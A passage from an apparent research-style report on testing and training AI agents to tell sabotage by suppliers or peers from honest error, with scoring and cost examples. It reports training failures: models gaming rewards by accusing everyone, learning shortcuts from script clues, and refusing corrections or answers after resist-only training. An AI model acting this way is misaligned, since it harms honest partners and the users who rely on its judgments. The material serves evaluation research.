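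| Sabotage | It reads $110 and writes $130 on large orders | Correct quotes on small orders | Bad faith |

The evaluator would build the test in five steps:

1. Write a program for each cause, so that the truth is never in doubt.
2. Run each program many times and keep the runs that end with the same $130 message.
3. Count how often each piece of evidence appears with each cause. Most evidence should appear with several causes, since a saboteur may also make honest mistakes.
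4. Mix the causes at a base rate that the model is told, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probability of each cause.
5. Ask the model for those probabilities and for an action.

The messages should have the same length, tone and layout whatever the cause, or a model could learn to associate longer notes with sabotage. The evaluator should also swap the sellers' names so that a model can't learn to suspect anything that favours Seller A.

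Some cases should be impossible to decide from the records. Suppose the records show only that the page listed $110 and the supplier sent $130. If 97 of every 100 runs with this evidence are honest errors and three are sabotage, the correct answer is a 3% chance of bad faith, whatever the cause in a particular run. A model that is sure of the cause is overconfident, even when it is right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers some support for including such cases, arguing that a failure often has several plausible explanations.

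The test should also include one decision that the cause should affect, such as whether to keep the supplier, and one that it should not, such as whether to read the price at checkout. Chu and Huang made a similar comparison using 36 pairs of histories. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. In all 36 pairs, Sonnet changed its action only when the best action changed, and always did so then, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 31 pairs.

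### Scoring beliefs, mistakes and costs

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if bad faith turns out to be present in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance, and so on for other values. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that always answered 1% would be calibrated if 1% of suppliers were hostile. The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. It is the average of

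(p − y)²

where p is the model's probability of bad faith and y is 1 if there was bad faith and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. In cases that the evidence can't decide, the evaluator should compare p with the correct probability instead, so that the score doesn't depend on luck.

Tests should count missed cases of bad faith separately from false accusations, because the two errors do different amounts of harm. If an agent unknowingly passes on a price that an attacker planted, blaming that agent should count as a false accusation, even though the attacker acted in bad faith.

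Ranking models by the cost of their actions can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. In one example, a model handles 1,000 orders for nine chairs, each with a different supplier, and ten of the suppliers are hostile. As before, relying on a hostile supplier costs $90, dropping an honest one costs $10, and a check costs $2 and always works. This example leaves out honest errors.

| Model | What it does | Accuracy | Hostile suppliers missed | Honest suppliers suspected | Total cost |
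|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Accepts every quote | 99.0% | 10 | 0 | $900 |
| Suspicious | Drops 59 suppliers, nine of them hostile | 94.9% | 1 | 50 | $590 |
| Careful | Suspects the same 59 but checks their quotes | 94.9% | 1 | 50 | $208 |

The trusting model is the most accurate because bad faith is rare, but it costs the most because it misses every case. The suspicious and careful models classify suppliers identically, but the careful one costs about a third as much because it responds better to those classifications. Only 15% of the suppliers it flags are hostile, which is enough to justify checking them but not dropping them.

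The ranking also depends on the costs and the base rate. If replacing an honest supplier costs $100, the suspicious model costs $5,090. For models that either rely on a supplier or drop it, the average cost per order is

b × m × H + (1 − b) × a × F

where b is the base rate, m the share of hostile suppliers missed, a the share of honest suppliers accused, and H and F the costs of each mistake. At a base rate of 0.16%, the lower of the two figures for malicious agent skills, the trusting model costs $144 per 1,000 orders and the suspicious one $519. At 3.3%, they cost $2,970 and $785. An evaluator that published m and a separately would let each firm work out which model suits its own suppliers.

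### How training can go wrong

A model trained on such cases will learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose it gains one point for exposing a saboteur and loses c points for accusing an honest supplier. Accusing then raises its expected score whenever the probability of bad faith is above c/(1 + c). If false accusations carry no penalty, the model scores best by accusing everyone. With the costs above and no chance to check, the right threshold is 10%, so c should be 1/9. Rewarding a model only for smooth cooperation is the opposite mistake, because it teaches the model never to suspect anyone.

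Nobody seems to have trained a model only to accuse, but there is good evidence from the related problem of persuasion. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions, with each reply branching into several possible continuations. They trained models to prefer the replies that led to more right answers. One version learned only from cases where it should resist persuasion, another only from cases where it should give way, and a third from an equal mix. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

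| Training | Kept a right answer under pressure | Accepted a correct answer | Adopted misinformation in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Only giving way | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Equal mix | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

The version trained only to resist adopted much less misinformation but rejected most corrections. It didn't even keep more right answers, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. The models are from 2024, but the problem comes from the reward and could affect newer models.

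Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined when a smaller model given the balanced training changed its mind, and found that this depended on how plausible it considered the two answers. The model had learned to judge claims rather than speakers, so the training would be little help to a purchasing agent that finds $110 and $130 equally plausible.

Scripted saboteurs can be too easy to recognise. In Zhou and colleagues' hardest setting, the bad peers were wrong every time, and GPT-5-mini picked out the reliable peer on 98.9% of MMLU-Pro questions. A saboteur that lies about one order in 100 would not leave such a consistent record of errors. Injected errors cause the same problem in failure tracing because they are much easier to find than natural ones.

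A model that learns to rely on a peer's good record can also do worse when that peer starts giving wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having the reliable peer suddenly give a wrong answer while a previously unreliable one gave the right answer. Gemini 3 Flash, using their procedure without training, saw its GPQA score fall from 97.5% to 35.0%, although it scored 90% with no peers. GPT-5-mini's score fell only from 85.0% to 75.0%, so some models apparently keep checking a trusted peer's answers against their own knowledge.

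Rewarding a model for identifying which peers are reliable can teach it shortcuts. When Zhou and colleagues gave a model the record and the new question together and also rewarded it for naming the reliable peer, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in maths and from 75.7% to 55.4% in coding. They found it was using clues in the latest answers to guess which peer was reliable. A model rewarded for naming saboteurs could similarly learn to recognise the habits of the script that plays them.

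There is some evidence that good habits don't carry over to new situations. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer quiz questions alongside supportive and misleading peers, then tested them on questions from different sources. Reinforcement learning often raised accuracy but widened the gap between how well models did alone and how well they did with peers. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had adapted too closely to the form of the test.

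Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a more encouraging result. When they paired a large model with a smaller one, the pair's accuracy on commonsense questions differed by 5.3 points depending on which model spoke first. Balanced training on trivia reduced the difference to 0.8 points. The benefit carried over to a new subject, but the partner was still an honest model of a familiar kind.

Neither study tested whether training against one kind of saboteur protects an agent from another. An evaluator could test this by keeping whole types of supplier out of training. For example, a model trained only against suppliers that inflate prices could be tested with one that leaves out warnings, or one that stays honest until a large order arrives. The same test should include honest suppliers that fail in unfamiliar ways, to show whether the model has learned to recognise bad faith or just to distrust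 anything new.
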